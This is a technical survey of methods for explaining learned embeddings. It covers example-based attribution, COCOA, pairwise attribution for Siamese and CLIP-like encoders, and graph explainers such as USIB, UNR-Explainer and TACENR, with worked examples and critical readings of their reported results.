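An explanation can point to training items instead of crediting features. For example, a heartbeat's embedding might be easier to understand from the five training heartbeats closest to it. Crabbé and van der Schaar call this example importance and describe two kinds.

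**Methods based on embeddings** look for training items with similar vectors. The simplest ranks them by distance. Another, SimplEx, tries to rebuild the embedding as a weighted average of training embeddings by minimising

$$\Big\|f(x)-\sum_n\lambda_n f(x^n)\Big\|\quad\text{with}\quad \lambda_n\ge 0,\ \sum_n\lambda_n=1$$

For an item at (1, 3) and training items at (0, 2), (2, 4) and (5, 0), the weights are ½, ½ and 0. Rotating or shifting the embeddings doesn't change these weights. A shift cancels out because the weights add up to 1, so these explanations don't have the problem with the origin that affects feature scores.

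**Methods based on the loss** estimate how the loss on x would change if a training item had been missing. Influence functions do this with the first and second derivatives of the loss. For each copy of the model saved during training, TracIn takes the dot product of the loss gradients for x and the training item and multiplies it by the learning rate, then adds up the results. If the decoder will not be used later, these calculations should include only the encoder's parameters. Crabbé and van der Schaar found no obvious way to apply these methods to contrastive losses, which compare pairs of items, so they could not use them on SimCLR.

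To test both kinds, they ranked 1,000 training items for each of 1,000 test items. The top-ranked items shared the test item's label much more often than the bottom-ranked ones, although the encoders were trained without labels. Methods based on embeddings usually did better than those based on the loss.

A list of nearby training items helps spot a strange embedding, such as a normal heartbeat among abnormal ones. However, it describes the item's position without explaining it, because it doesn't show what the neighbours have in common. Loss-based methods come closer to identifying a cause, but they explain the loss on an item, which may have little to do with its neighbours.

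### Comparing encoders trained for different tasks

Feature and example scores can also show whether two encoders rely on the same information, even if their dimensions don't correspond. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared four MNIST encoders. Three came from autoencoders trained to reproduce images, remove noise or fill in missing pixels, and the fourth came from a digit classifier. The table gives the average correlation between the scores for each pair.

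| Encoders | Feature scores | Example scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing and removing noise | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Reproducing and filling in | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Removing noise and filling in | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Reproducing and classifying | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Removing noise and classifying | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Filling in and classifying | 0.32 | 0.07 |

Scores for which pixels mattered were moderately consistent across the encoders, but scores for which training images were similar were hardly consistent at all. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that embeddings trained for different tasks are not interchangeable. They also argue that classification is a special case when scoring examples, because labels group images using information the autoencoders don't have.

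The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than it looks. The comparison includes no pair of encoders trained for the same task from different random starts. If such pairs also correlated at around 0.4 for features and 0.1 for examples, the differences would come from retraining, not the task. The gap between the classifier and the autoencoders is also small compared with the variation between runs. For instance, example scores correlated at 0.10 (standard deviation 0.04) between the encoders trained to reproduce the input and to remove noise, and at 0.07 (standard deviation 0.03) between those trained to reproduce the input and to classify.

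### Why an item is closer to one group than another

The dot product with an item's own embedding shows what made the vector what it is, but people often want to know why an item is close to a particular group. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, proposed a method for this called COCOA. The user chooses a corpus C, the group of interest, and a foil F, the group to compare it with. The number to explain is the item's average similarity to the corpus minus its average similarity to the foil:

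$$\gamma(x')=\frac1{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\cos\big(f(x'),f(c)\big)-\frac1{|F|}\sum_{v\in F}\cos\big(f(x'),f(v)\big)$$

This equals the dot product of two vectors. One is f(x′) scaled to length 1, and the other is the average direction of the corpus minus the average direction of the foil. A feature gets a high score if it turns the embedding towards the corpus and away from the foil.

The choice of foil can completely change the explanation. The item x = (1, 2) from before has the embedding (1, 3). Suppose A has the embedding (2, 3), B has (−1, 3) and C has (1, 0). We use dot products instead of cosines to keep the numbers simple.

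| Question | Corpus minus foil | Score of first feature | Score of second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is x closer to A than to B? | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Why is x closer to A than to C? | (1, 3) | 4 | 6 |

A and B differ only in the first dimension, which depends only on the first feature. The second feature therefore cannot explain why x is closer to A than to B, but it helps explain why x is closer to A than to C.

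With dot products, these scores also don't depend on the origin. Adding the same vector to every embedding leaves the difference between corpus and foil unchanged and adds only a constant to the number being explained. The main version of COCOA uses cosines, so it doesn't have this advantage.

Lin and colleagues compared COCOA with scores based on an item's similarity to itself. They used SimCLR on ImageNet photographs, another self-supervised encoder (SimSiam) on CIFAR-10, and the second-to-last layer of a bone X-ray classifier. The corpus was usually 100 images from one class, and the foil was 1,500 random training images. They began with a blurred image, restored its pixels in order of importance, and measured the probability that a classifier assigned to the corpus class. The table shows the average probability over this process (higher is better) when they computed the scores with RISE,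 which randomly masks an image many times.

| Images | Corpus | Random order | Similarity to itself | COCOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Image's own class | 0.269 | 0.396 | 0.456 |
| CIFAR-10 | Image's own class | 0.329 | 0.630 | 0.663 |
| X-rays | Image's own class | 0.624 | 0.704 | 0.840 |
| ImageNet | Another class | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |
| CIFAR-10 | Another class | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.107 |
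| X-rays | Another class | 0.406 | 0.330 | 0.590 |

When the corpus was another class, the image's similarity to itself did worse than a random order. This makes sense, because the pixels that make a picture of a dog resemble itself are often the ones that make it look least like a cat. When the corpus was the image's own class, COCOA's lead was smaller, and it did not always lead. With integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, for example, COCOA scored 0.386 and similarity to itself scored 0.403.

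This is a better test than checking whether important pixels increase the number COCOA explains, because the classifier is separate from that number. COCOA also did best on the second check, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge is unsurprising.

COCOA needs few corpus examples. A single image could give good results, and results hardly changed once the corpus had at least 20. For CLIP, which embeds images and captions in the same space, the corpus can even be a caption. Lin and colleagues used captions such as "This is a photo of a" followed by a noun, and COCOA found the zebras, bicycles or bees in a picture, though they showed this on only a few images. COCOA can't explain similarity to a group the encoder has learned nothing about. It would still return scores, so it is worth checking first that the embeddings distinguish the corpus from the foil. For nodes in a graph, the corpus and foil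 can be sets of similar and dissimilar nodes.

### Explaining which parts of two inputs match

COCOA keeps the comparison items fixed and credits only the parts of one input. Explaining why two particular texts are similar, or why an image matches a caption, may require connecting parts of one with parts of the other.

*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) works without such connections, using gradients to produce heat maps of the parts of an image and a caption that matter to CLIP's similarity score. On pictures of simple objects, the maps suggested that CLIP could tell colours apart but was less able to distinguish shapes and materials. Adding a word for an object's location to the caption did not change how well the map matched the object. Heat maps can therefore show that an encoder ignores part of a caption, but not which word matches which part of the image.

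Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to pairs of features. A Siamese encoder applies the same model to two inputs and compares the embeddings. Their method starts with the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every dimension with respect to every feature, and averages it along the line from the baseline to each input. With J and K as the averaged tables for inputs s and t, the score for feature i of s and feature j of t is

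$$A_{ij}=(s_i-\bar s_i)\,\big(J^\top K\big)_{ij}\,(t_j-\bar t_j)$$

Suppose the encoder W from before embeds x = (1, 2) and a second input y = (2, 1). The embeddings are (1, 3) and (2, 3), and their dot product is 11.

| | First feature of y | Second feature of y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature of x | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Second feature of x | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 11 |

With y fixed, ordinary integrated gradients would give the two features of x the row totals, 5 and 6. These totals show that both features matter, but not that most of each one's credit comes from the first feature of y.

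The scores always add up to the dot product of f(s) − f(s̄) and f(t) − f(t̄), so shifting the origin doesn't change them. But the sum equals the similarity score only under certain conditions, such as when the baselines' embeddings are at the origin. For instance, after adding (0, −3) to every embedding, the table still adds up to 11, but the dot product of x and y falls to 2. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes an exact version of the method in which the scores must add up to the similarity, but this version requires fine-tuning the encoder. An approximate version works with existing encoders, and the survey reports that the approximate results correlate well enough with the exact ones.

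In a pilot study of sentence encoders, Möller and colleagues found that a few pairs of words could dominate the similarity score, and that the encoders gave more weight to nouns and verbs. But the encoders needed most of the words to predict similarity accurately. A short list of the strongest pairs can therefore be a poor summary of why two sentences are similar.

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applied the method to CLIP-like models to score each pair of a word and an image patch, then compared the scores with where people look in a scene while listening to a sentence. Agreement with human gaze suggests that a model matches words to images somewhat as people do. It is not direct evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because a faithful explanation of a model that works differently from people should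 differ from where people look.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, took an approach that needs no gradients. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random parts of the image and caption, computes the similarity of what is left, and fits a simple formula to the results:

$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

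M is the set of visible parts, e_i is the effect of one part, and e_ij is the extra effect of two parts together. Unlike Möller and colleagues' scores, the pair effects e_ij include pairs within the same image or caption. Each part stays visible with probability p. A higher p keeps the inputs closer to normal images and captions, which matters because an encoder may respond unpredictably to a mostly hidden image.

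Adding p times a part's pair effects to its own effect turns FIxLIP's scores into an ordinary heat map. Suppose a dog in a photo and the word "dog" have no effect separately but together add 0.3 to the similarity. With p = 0.5, the heat map gives each of them 0.15 and no longer shows that they matter only as a pair. Baniecki and colleagues found that methods that include pairs outperformed heat maps on two image collections, MS COCO and ImageNet.

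The main difficulty is the number of pairs. An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, of which 5,880 are between a patch and a token. FIxLIP saves time by encoding the masked images and masked captions separately and then comparing every image with every caption. For example, 100 of each give 10,000 similarity scores from 200 encodings. Baniecki and colleagues report that this made the calculation 5 to 20 times more efficient. They also suggest computing pairs only for the patches and tokens that matter most, but this can miss those that have little effect except as a pair.

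### Crediting attributes and edges in a graph

Feature scores apply directly to a GNN's attributes. In the ten-paper graph, L1's embedding after one round of averaging is (⅔, 0, ⅓). With a zero baseline, the words on L and L2 each score 2/9, and L1's own word scores 1/9. The scores add up to 5/9, the squared length of the embedding. Each neighbour's word gets more credit than L1's own because both neighbours have the word "gene".

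Removing edges is one way to score them. The dot product between L1's recomputed embedding and its original embedding is 5/9 with both of L1's edges and 3/9 with neither. The difference is 2/9, so by symmetry each edge has a Shapley value of 1/9. The edge between L and L2 gets zero, even though it determines which paper is closest to L1.

Scoring edges separately can also highlight edges scattered across the graph. Hajiramezanali et al. designed grXAI, their wrapper for explaining whole-graph embeddings, to return a connected subgraph instead, which they argue is easier for people to understand. They report that grXAI worked well across several unsupervised tasks and training methods.

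Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explanation for Unsupervised Graph-Level Representation Learning*, used mutual information instead of a dot product. Simply looking for the subgraph S that shares the most information with the embedding Z does not work, because no subgraph can share more than the full graph G does. The full graph would therefore always be a best answer. Their method, USIB, adds a penalty for keeping too much of the graph:

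$$\max_S\; I(Z;S)-\beta\, I(G;S)$$

The first term rewards information about the embedding, and β sets how strongly the second term favours a smaller explanation. Both terms are hard to compute. USIB estimates the first by training a network to tell whether a subgraph and an embedding belong together. It replaces the second with an upper bound, which is the uncertainty that results from assuming each edge is kept or dropped independently.

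Zheng and colleagues tested USIB on three collections of molecules and proteins and on BA3, a set of artificial graphs that each contain a house, cycle or grid pattern. They kept between 10% and 90% of the edges, embedded the resulting subgraphs, and measured how accurately a classifier could label them. The table shows average accuracy for InfoGraph, one of the three encoders they tested.

| Graphs | Best other method without labels | USIB | Best method with labels |
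|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 68.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| NCI1 | 54.8 | 56.7 | 59.9 |
| PROTEINS | 63.3 | 64.5 | 66.3 |
| BA3 | 80.6 | 92.6 | 90.0 |

USIB is clearly better than the other methods that don't use labels only on the artificial graphs. On Mutagenicity and PROTEINS, its lead is smaller than the standard deviation across runs. The comparison is also not very demanding, because those other methods explained the embedding's length and ignored its direction.

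Accuracy may also be a poor measure of the explanations, because a subgraph can support accurate classification without showing everything that shaped the embedding. On BA3, where the correct edges are known, USIB's top five edges included on average only 27% of the pattern's edges. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since a pattern can have more than five edges, but USIB clearly missed many of them. Zheng and colleagues found that InfoGraph could classify these graphs well without the complete pattern, perhaps because the node features contained some of the same information.

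Zheng and colleagues also prove that the subgraph shares as much information with the embedding as with a task's labels if the embedding keeps all the graph's information about the labels and contains nothing else about the graph. An embedding that serves several tasks will usually fail the second condition for each of them. USIB may still explain such an embedding, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that the subgraph it finds will be relevant to any particular task.

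There is evidence that gradients explain similarities between nodes better than mutual information does. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* found that keeping the inputs chosen by gradient methods changed similarity scores in predictable ways, and that discarding them had a clearly different effect. Much smaller versions of these explanations had the same effect. Explanations based on mutual information lacked these properties.

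## Finding the connections that keep a node among its neighbours

Crediting inputs for a node's own vector can miss an edge that decides which nodes are nearest to it. For L1, it misses the edge between L and L2. Kang and colleagues' UNR-Explainer looks for such edges directly. It is a counterfactual method because it searches for a small set of edges whose removal would change the node's nearest neighbours.

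### Counting replaced neighbours

A change in the node's vector would be too weak a goal for this search. After one round of averaging, for example, deleting any one of L's four edges changes its embedding. Kang and colleagues therefore measure the share of the k nearest neighbours that a deletion replaces, and call this score importance:

$$\text{Importance}=\frac{|N_k(v)\setminus N'_k(v)|}{k}$$

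N_k(v) is the set of the k nodes closest to v by Euclidean distance, and N′_k(v) is the corresponding set after the deletion. The numerator counts the nodes in the first set but not the second. The encoder's weights stay fixed, and only the embeddings change. This suits GNNs, which can embed an altered graph immediately, whereas node2vec would need retraining after every deletion.

The table shows how to calculate the score for L1 with k = 5, again with one round of averaging as the encoder. Distances from L1 are in brackets.

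| Place | All edges | Without L1–L | Without L1–L and L1–L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L2 (0) | L2 (0.24) | R4 (0.94) |
| 2 | L4 (0.12) | L4 (0.35) | R3 (0.94) |
| 3 | L (0.19) | R4 (0.61) | L4 (1.06) |
| 4 | L3 (0.47) | L (0.71) | R (1.13) |
| 5 | R4 (0.66) | L3 (0.71) | L (1.41) |
| Score | | 0 | 0.4 |

Deleting the edge to L moves L1's embedding by 0.24 and reorders the list, but the same five papers remain, so the score is 0. Deleting both edges leaves L1 with only its own word, "network". R3 and R then replace L2 and L3, and the score is 2/5. (Five papers tie for the last place at 1.41, and the table gives it to L.)

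*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) compares models by the overlap of their neighbour sets, partly because this score does not depend on the choice of axes.

### Growing a set of edges from the node

Even a modest graph contains far too many sets of edges to try them all, so UNR-Explainer uses Monte Carlo tree search. This technique, also used in game-playing programs, tries moves more often when they have already led to good results.

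1. The search starts at the node to explain. Each move goes to a neighbouring node in the graph and adds the edge between the two to a candidate set.
2. Where several moves are possible, the search picks the one with the highest value of

$$Q+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln C_0}{C}}$$

Q is the best score so far of any candidate using this move, C is the number of times the search has tried the move, C₀ is the number of visits at the start, and λ is 1.
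3. With probability 0.2, the search jumps back to the starting node and takes a random move other than the one with the highest formula value.
4. At the end of a known path, the search samples up to three neighbours of the last node as possible new moves.
5. It deletes the candidate's edges from the graph, recomputes the embeddings and counts the replaced neighbours. It uses this score as the reward to update Q for every move on the path.
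6. The search ends when a candidate replaces all the neighbours, or after 1,000 rounds. It returns the highest-scoring candidate, or the smallest of them if several tie.

The formula balances high-scoring moves against rarely tried ones. Suppose the search has tried one move ten times, with a best score of 0.8, and another twice, with a best score of 0.4. After these 12 visits, the formula gives the moves values of 1.30 and 1.51, so the search tries the second move again.

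The restart is Kang and colleagues' main change to the standard technique. They argue that an ordinary search tends to follow long paths away from the node, because returning to a visited node adds no edge and so earns no extra reward. Their proof assumes that removing more edges always replaces at least as many neighbours, which is not always true. With k = 1 in the ten-paper graph, L2 stops being L1's nearest neighbour when the edge between L and L2 is deleted. Deleting the edge between L and L1 as well makes L2 the nearest neighbour again, because L1 and L2 then have identical embeddings.

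The search measures each reward directly, so it can work even where the assumption fails. On Cora, the restart cut the average time per node from 8.1 to 4.6 seconds, and the score hardly changed (0.955 without it and 0.960 with it). The explanations grew from 3.7 to 4.5 edges, although the main results give an average of 3.8 for the same graph. A search that instead pruned nodes from the graph took at least 146 seconds and left more than 25 edges.

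The stopping rule weakens the claim that the explanations are minimal. The search stops at the first candidate that replaces every neighbour, without looking for a smaller one. The preference for small sets matters only when no candidate has reached a score of 1.

### Results on citation graphs

Kang and colleagues tested the method with k = 5 on GraphSAGE embeddings of Cora and CiteSeer and on DGI embeddings of PubMed. The baselines removed one or two random edges next to the node, the edges along a random walk from it, or the edges that TAGE selected without its task stage. The table gives the average share of neighbours replaced and the number of edges removed on Cora.

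| Edges removed | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Edges (Cora) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random adjacent edge | 0.465 | 0.551 | 0.623 | 1.0 |
| Two random adjacent edges | 0.659 | 0.714 | 0.724 | 2.0 |
| Random walk | 0.544 | 0.643 | 0.631 | 3.6 |
| Random walk with restart | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.662 | 3.8 |
| TAGE | 0.482 | 0.487 | 0.268 | 5.4 |
| UNR-Explainer | 0.960 | 0.910 | 0.903 | 3.8 |

They also report validity, the share of nodes for which all five neighbours changed. On Cora, validity was 0.911 for UNR-Explainer and 0.428 for two random edges. The gap was narrower on CiteSeer (0.778 versus 0.503) and PubMed (0.847 versus 0.639).

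These leads are large, but the reported score is the quantity that the search maximises. UNR-Explainer can try up to 1,000 candidates for a node and keep the best, while each random baseline is run once. A fairer test would give random selection the same number of attempts and edges. The comparison also disadvantages TAGE, which is designed to find edges that are enough to reproduce the embedding. Removing those edges may change little if the remaining edges carry the same information, so TAGE's low score doesn't show that it fails at this task.

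Kang and colleagues did not compare their method with deleting all of the node's own edges. In the table, deleting two random edges next to the node replaced more neighbours than deleting 3.6 edges along a random walk, so the node's own edges seem to matter most. From the reported numbers of nodes and edges, deleting all of them would remove an average of 4.0 edges per node on Cora, 2.9 on CiteSeer and 4.5 on PubMed. UNR-Explainer's sets averaged 3.8, 2.8 and 3.7. If deleting all of the node's edges replaces about as many neighbours as deleting these sets, the search adds little on Cora and CiteSeer.

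*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) compared an earlier counterfactual method for predictions with this baseline, with mixed results. On Tree-Cycles, a graph described below, deleting all of a node's edges removed 2.11 edges on average and changed 54% of predictions, while the method's search removed 2.09 and changed 79%. On the denser BA-Shapes, deleting all of a node's edges changed more predictions than the search (79% against 61%) but removed more than four times as many edges. There is no comparable result for neighbours.

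### Results on graphs with planted patterns

Three artificial graphs contain repeated patterns attached to a larger base: houses in BA-Shapes, cycles in Tree-Cycles and grids in Tree-Grids. Kang and colleagues treated a node's pattern as the correct explanation. Precision is the share of the chosen edges that belong to that pattern.

| Graph | Replaced: two random edges | Replaced: UNR-Explainer | Precision: two random edges | Precision: UNR-Explainer |
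|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.817 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.923 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.895 | 0.903 |
| Tree-Grids | 0.633 | 0.994 | 0.959 | 0.943 |

Random deletion does almost as well as the search on Tree-Cycles, which is not surprising, since most nodes on a cycle have only two edges and removing both cuts them off. On Tree-Grids the search has a clear advantage, though it removed 3.6 edges instead of two. Removing one random edge there replaced slightly more neighbours than removing two (0.683 against 0.633), which is further evidence that removing more edges does not always have a greater effect.

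Precision does not distinguish the methods because, as Kang and colleagues explain, few edges connect a pattern to the base, so almost any edge next to a pattern's node lies inside the pattern. It is also doubtful that the pattern is the right answer, since these graphs were made for testing explanations of a classifier that recognises the patterns, and an embedding trained without labels need not encode them. On the two tree graphs, a classifier using the embeddings scored only 0.583 and 0.587 with two classes, so the embeddings may hold little information about the patterns.

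Random edits can also look like good explanations of predictions. In *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026) tried every combination of up to two deletions and two additions until a graph's label changed. On four artificial collections, this search always changed the label, with fewer than 1.3 edits on average, but only 24% to 65% of the edits touched the pattern that determined the label. They conclude that high validity and small size are not enough to judge a counterfactual explanation. They left out the random baseline for node labels because random edits close to a node are much more likely to change its prediction.

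### When neighbours change without a large move

A tiny change of position can produce a score of 1. Suppose a node lies at 0 on a line, with five nodes at −1 and five more at 1.02. Moving the node by 0.02 towards the second group replaces all five of its nearest neighbours. If the second group were at 10 instead, the node could move 4 towards it and keep the same five neighbours.

Sumiya (2026), in *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures*, proves that a node's k nearest neighbours cannot change if every node moves by less than a quarter of the gap between that node's distances to its kth and (k+1)th nearest neighbours. If only that node moves, the limit is half the gap. In a crowded region the gap is small, so the guarantee covers only very small moves. High dimensions can have a similar effect. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in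 LLMs* (2025) explains that when all distances from a point are nearly equal, a little noise is likely to change which points are closest.

The tree graphs look like extreme cases. For Tree-Cycles, Kang and colleagues report a silhouette coefficient of 0.998 out of a maximum of 1, where higher values mean tighter and better separated clusters. This implies that nodes are typically about 500 times closer to their own cluster than to the other one. Many embeddings must be nearly identical relative to the overall spread, so very small differences could decide which five are a node's nearest neighbours.

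The score also depends on the size of the graph. Five neighbours are 0.18% of the papers in Cora but only 0.025% of those in PubMed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) study neighbour overlap between two models and show that adding items while keeping k fixed brings the boundary of the neighbour set closer to each item, so the comparison depends on smaller distances. The same applies when comparing embeddings before and after a deletion, so the scores for Cora and PubMed do not measure changes on the same scale. Scores for different values of k are not comparable either. On Cora, the score fell as k rose.

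A high score also doesn't show whether the node or its neighbours moved, and Kang and colleagues note that the score can stay low when they all move together. They derive both points from an upper bound on the score, based on how far the node moves relative to its neighbours. But their proof assumes that the share of replaced neighbours is proportional to the change in distance. This is false in the example on the line, where a move of 0.02 gives the highest possible score.

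Kang and colleagues' score counts a neighbour that slips from fifth to sixth place as much as one that drops to last. The score would be much easier to interpret alongside two more numbers, the distance the node moved compared with its usual distance to its neighbours, and how far away the old neighbours ended up. *embComp* (2019), a tool for comparing embeddings, reports both overlap and spread, which measures how far a neighbourhood stretches in the second embedding.

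Some of a node's neighbours may also be an accident of training. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) cites early evidence that word embeddings trained with identical settings except for the random seed had substantially different nearest neighbours. UNR-Explainer finds the edges responsible for a node's neighbours in one trained model, even if another run would have produced different neighbours.

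### Effects on links and clusters

Better evidence would come from a measure the search did not maximise, and Kang and colleagues tried two. For link prediction, they predicted a link between a node and each of its five nearest neighbours, then measured how much the success of these predictions changed after the deletions. On Cora the change was 0.051 for UNR-Explainer and 0.021 for two random edges, and on CiteSeer it was 0.054 and 0.035.

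This is only partly independent, because the predictions come from the same five neighbours that the search tries to replace. The changes are also surprisingly small. The original accuracy on Cora was 0.570, and UNR-Explainer replaced 96% of the neighbours. If the new neighbours had been unrelated papers, most of the correct predictions should have failed. Many of the new neighbours were probably about as good for predicting links as the old ones, as one would expect if the nodes had moved only a short way.

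The clustering results are more encouraging. Here the measure was the share of a node's 20 nearest neighbours that belonged to its original cluster.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any deletion | 0.866 | 0.863 | 0.697 |
| Two random adjacent edges | 0.520 | 0.401 | 0.299 |
| UNR-Explainer | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.243 |

The search used only five neighbours, so an effect on the nearest 20 shows that the deletions did more than swap a few nodes at the boundary. After the deletions, most of the 20 came from other clusters. However, deleting random edges produced much of the same effect, including almost 90% of the fall on PubMed. The clusters were also poorly separated, with silhouette coefficients between 0.07 and 0.18, so a node near the edge of one cluster may not have to move far to reach another.

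Kang and colleagues show how someone might use the output in a case study of co-authors at NIPS, a machine learning conference. They embedded the co-author network and grouped the researchers with k-means. Caglar Gulcehre was in the same cluster as Yoshua Bengio, whose papers are mainly about deep learning and machine learning in general. After they removed the edges that UNR-Explainer had selected, Gulcehre moved to the cluster of Nicolas Heess, who works mainly on reinforcement learning. This suggests that particular collaborations kept Gulcehre in Bengio's cluster, an explanation that is easy to understand and to check against his publications. But this is one chosen example, and they did not test whether removing other co-author links would have had the same effect.

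### What a list of edges cannot express

UNR-Explainer returns only edges. Papanikou and Pitoura's comparison of methods lists it as explaining the whole representation, but only through the importance of edges.

No set of deleted edges can reveal that an attribute keeps a node among its neighbours. For example, the hub L's five nearest neighbours are L4, L1, L2, L3 and R4. If we delete all four of L's edges, its embedding becomes (1, 0, 0), but its five nearest neighbours are still the same papers because of its word, "gene". A low score can therefore mean that attributes keep a node among its neighbours, but it could equally mean that few other nodes are close enough to replace those neighbours, or that the search missed the right edges.

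Roles cause a different problem. Suppose the encoder receives degrees instead of words, so that L and R have identical embeddings. Deleting L's edge to L1 lowers L's degree and separates the two hubs. The method could then return that edge as the reason for their closeness, although deleting the edge to L2 would have had the same effect. The two papers are close because they have the same number of edges, which a list of particular edges doesn't express.

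Even when the right edge appears in the list, its effect could have several causes. An edge brings a neighbour's attributes into the average, raises the node's degree and shortens paths to other nodes, and deleting it removes all three at once. The method also tests only deletions, so it cannot identify a missing citation that would bring a paper closer to a particular group. Villia and colleagues give a similar example for predictions, in which a model predicts that two drugs are safe together. Adding an interaction with a third drug might reverse that prediction, and no deletion would reveal this.

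For a single neighbour, it is simpler to explain the similarity score for that pair. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* notes that a gradient explanation needs one backward pass through the GNN, whereas UNR-Explainer may have to recompute embeddings and neighbours 1,000 times. The gradient explanation would still attribute the score to parts of the input graph, so finding out whether two papers are close because of their connections, their roles or their words requires an explanation that includes all three as features.

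## Attributing a node's position to proximity, structure and attributes

Explaining a node's position by its proximity, structure and attributes requires finding which of these features are associated with similar embeddings. Earlier work did this for proximity alone.

### Explaining distances by shared neighbourhoods

Shakespeare and Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Node Embedding Distances Through n-order Proximity Neighbourhoods*, asked whether the distance between two embeddings reveals how closely the nodes were connected in the graph. Recommender systems rely on such distances when they suggest artists similar to one a listener likes. The study used two networks from the music service Deezer, one of 5,950 artists based on playlists and one of 2,681 based on listening sessions. An edge joins two artists who appear together more often than chance predicts, and its weight is

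$$S_{ij}=\max\Big(\log_2\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)},\,0\Big)$$

Here p(i, j) is the share of all co-occurrences that contain both artists, and p(i) is the share that involve artist i.

Shakespeare and Roth distinguished three kinds of connection:

- A direct connection is an edge, and its strength is S_ij.
- A two-step connection joins artists who have no edge but share neighbours. Its strength is the cosine similarity between their rows in the table S.
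- A four-step connection comes from repeating this calculation on the two-step strengths.

They divided each kind of connection into four classes from weak to strong, and put pairs with no connection in a fifth. For each artist and class, they widened a circle around the artist's embedding in equal steps of cosine distance and recorded the share of the class inside it. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these shares and measured the area under it relative to the same area for all artists. The area is larger when the class lies nearby. The final score is the average dissimilarity between the classes' distributions of areas. A high score means that connections of different strengths tend to produce different distances.

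The table gives the scores for 128-dimensional embeddings from five models. SVD (singular value decomposition) approximates the matrix S by a product of smaller matrices. One version of SDNE emphasises edges and the other shared neighbours.

| Network | Connection | SVD | SDNE (shared neighbours) | SDNE (edges) | node2vec | DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Direct | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
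| Sessions | Two-step | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Sessions | Four-step | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Playlists | Direct | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Playlists | Two-step | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Playlists | Four-step | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

SVD has the highest score in five of the six rows, and Shakespeare and Roth recommend it where people need to interpret distances. However, its lead on two-step connections is largely built in. SVD factors S as BΣCᵀ, where the columns of B and of C are perpendicular and have length 1, and it uses BΣ as the embedding. If it keeps all dimensions, then

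$$(B\Sigma)(B\Sigma)^\top=B\Sigma C^\top C\,\Sigma B^\top=SS^\top$$

The cosine similarity between two artists' embeddings then equals the cosine similarity between their rows in S, which is how the study defined two-step strength. With 128 dimensions, SVD approximates this similarity. This may also help SVD capture direct connections, because direct and two-step strengths had an average correlation of about 0.64 in both networks.

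The score would also be just as high if strongly connected artists were farther apart than weakly connected ones, as long as the distances differed.

The classes also seem to overlap. In the session network, the reported counts for the three kinds of connection add to 3,694,452 pairs, but 2,681 artists form only 3,592,540 pairs. The formula for four-step connections excludes pairs with a two-step connection but not pairs with an edge, so nearly all pairs with an edge must also have counted as four-step pairs. That leaves at most 77 pairs with no connection, which is too few for a useful comparison.

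Even without these problems, the scores would describe an embedding on average and would not explain why a particular node is where it is. Gradients can explain the similarity of a single pair of nodes, and their signs separate edges that raise it from edges that lower it. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* tested this with a graph autoencoder on Cora. Keeping only the positive edges, weighted by their scores, raised the similarity by 0.118 on average, and keeping only the negative ones lowered it by 0.076. For DGI embeddings of a network of actors, however, both groups lowered the similarity, so the signs were not reliable everywhere.

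### TACENR step by step

Papanikou and Pitoura designed TACENR to attribute one node's position to proximity, structural and attribute features. It fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one, to the similarities between that node and a selection of other nodes.

1. Choose the node v to explain.
2. Rank the other nodes by how similar their embeddings are to v's.
3. Take the most similar nodes (the affinity set) and the least similar (the divergence set). In the experiments, the two sets together contained 10% of the graph's nodes.
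4. Describe each of these comparison nodes by its attributes, its structural features and its proximity to v.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts each comparison node's cosine similarity to v from these features:

$$\cos(z_v,z_u)\approx\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j\,x_j(v,u)$$

Here u is a comparison node, x_j is the j-th feature, and the fit chooses the coefficients β to minimise the squared error.

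6. Read the coefficients. A positive one means that, with the other features held constant, nodes with a higher value of that feature tend to be more similar to v.

TACENR never changes the graph, so it doesn't need to compute new embeddings. It therefore works for node2vec as well as for GNNs. It also works without labels.

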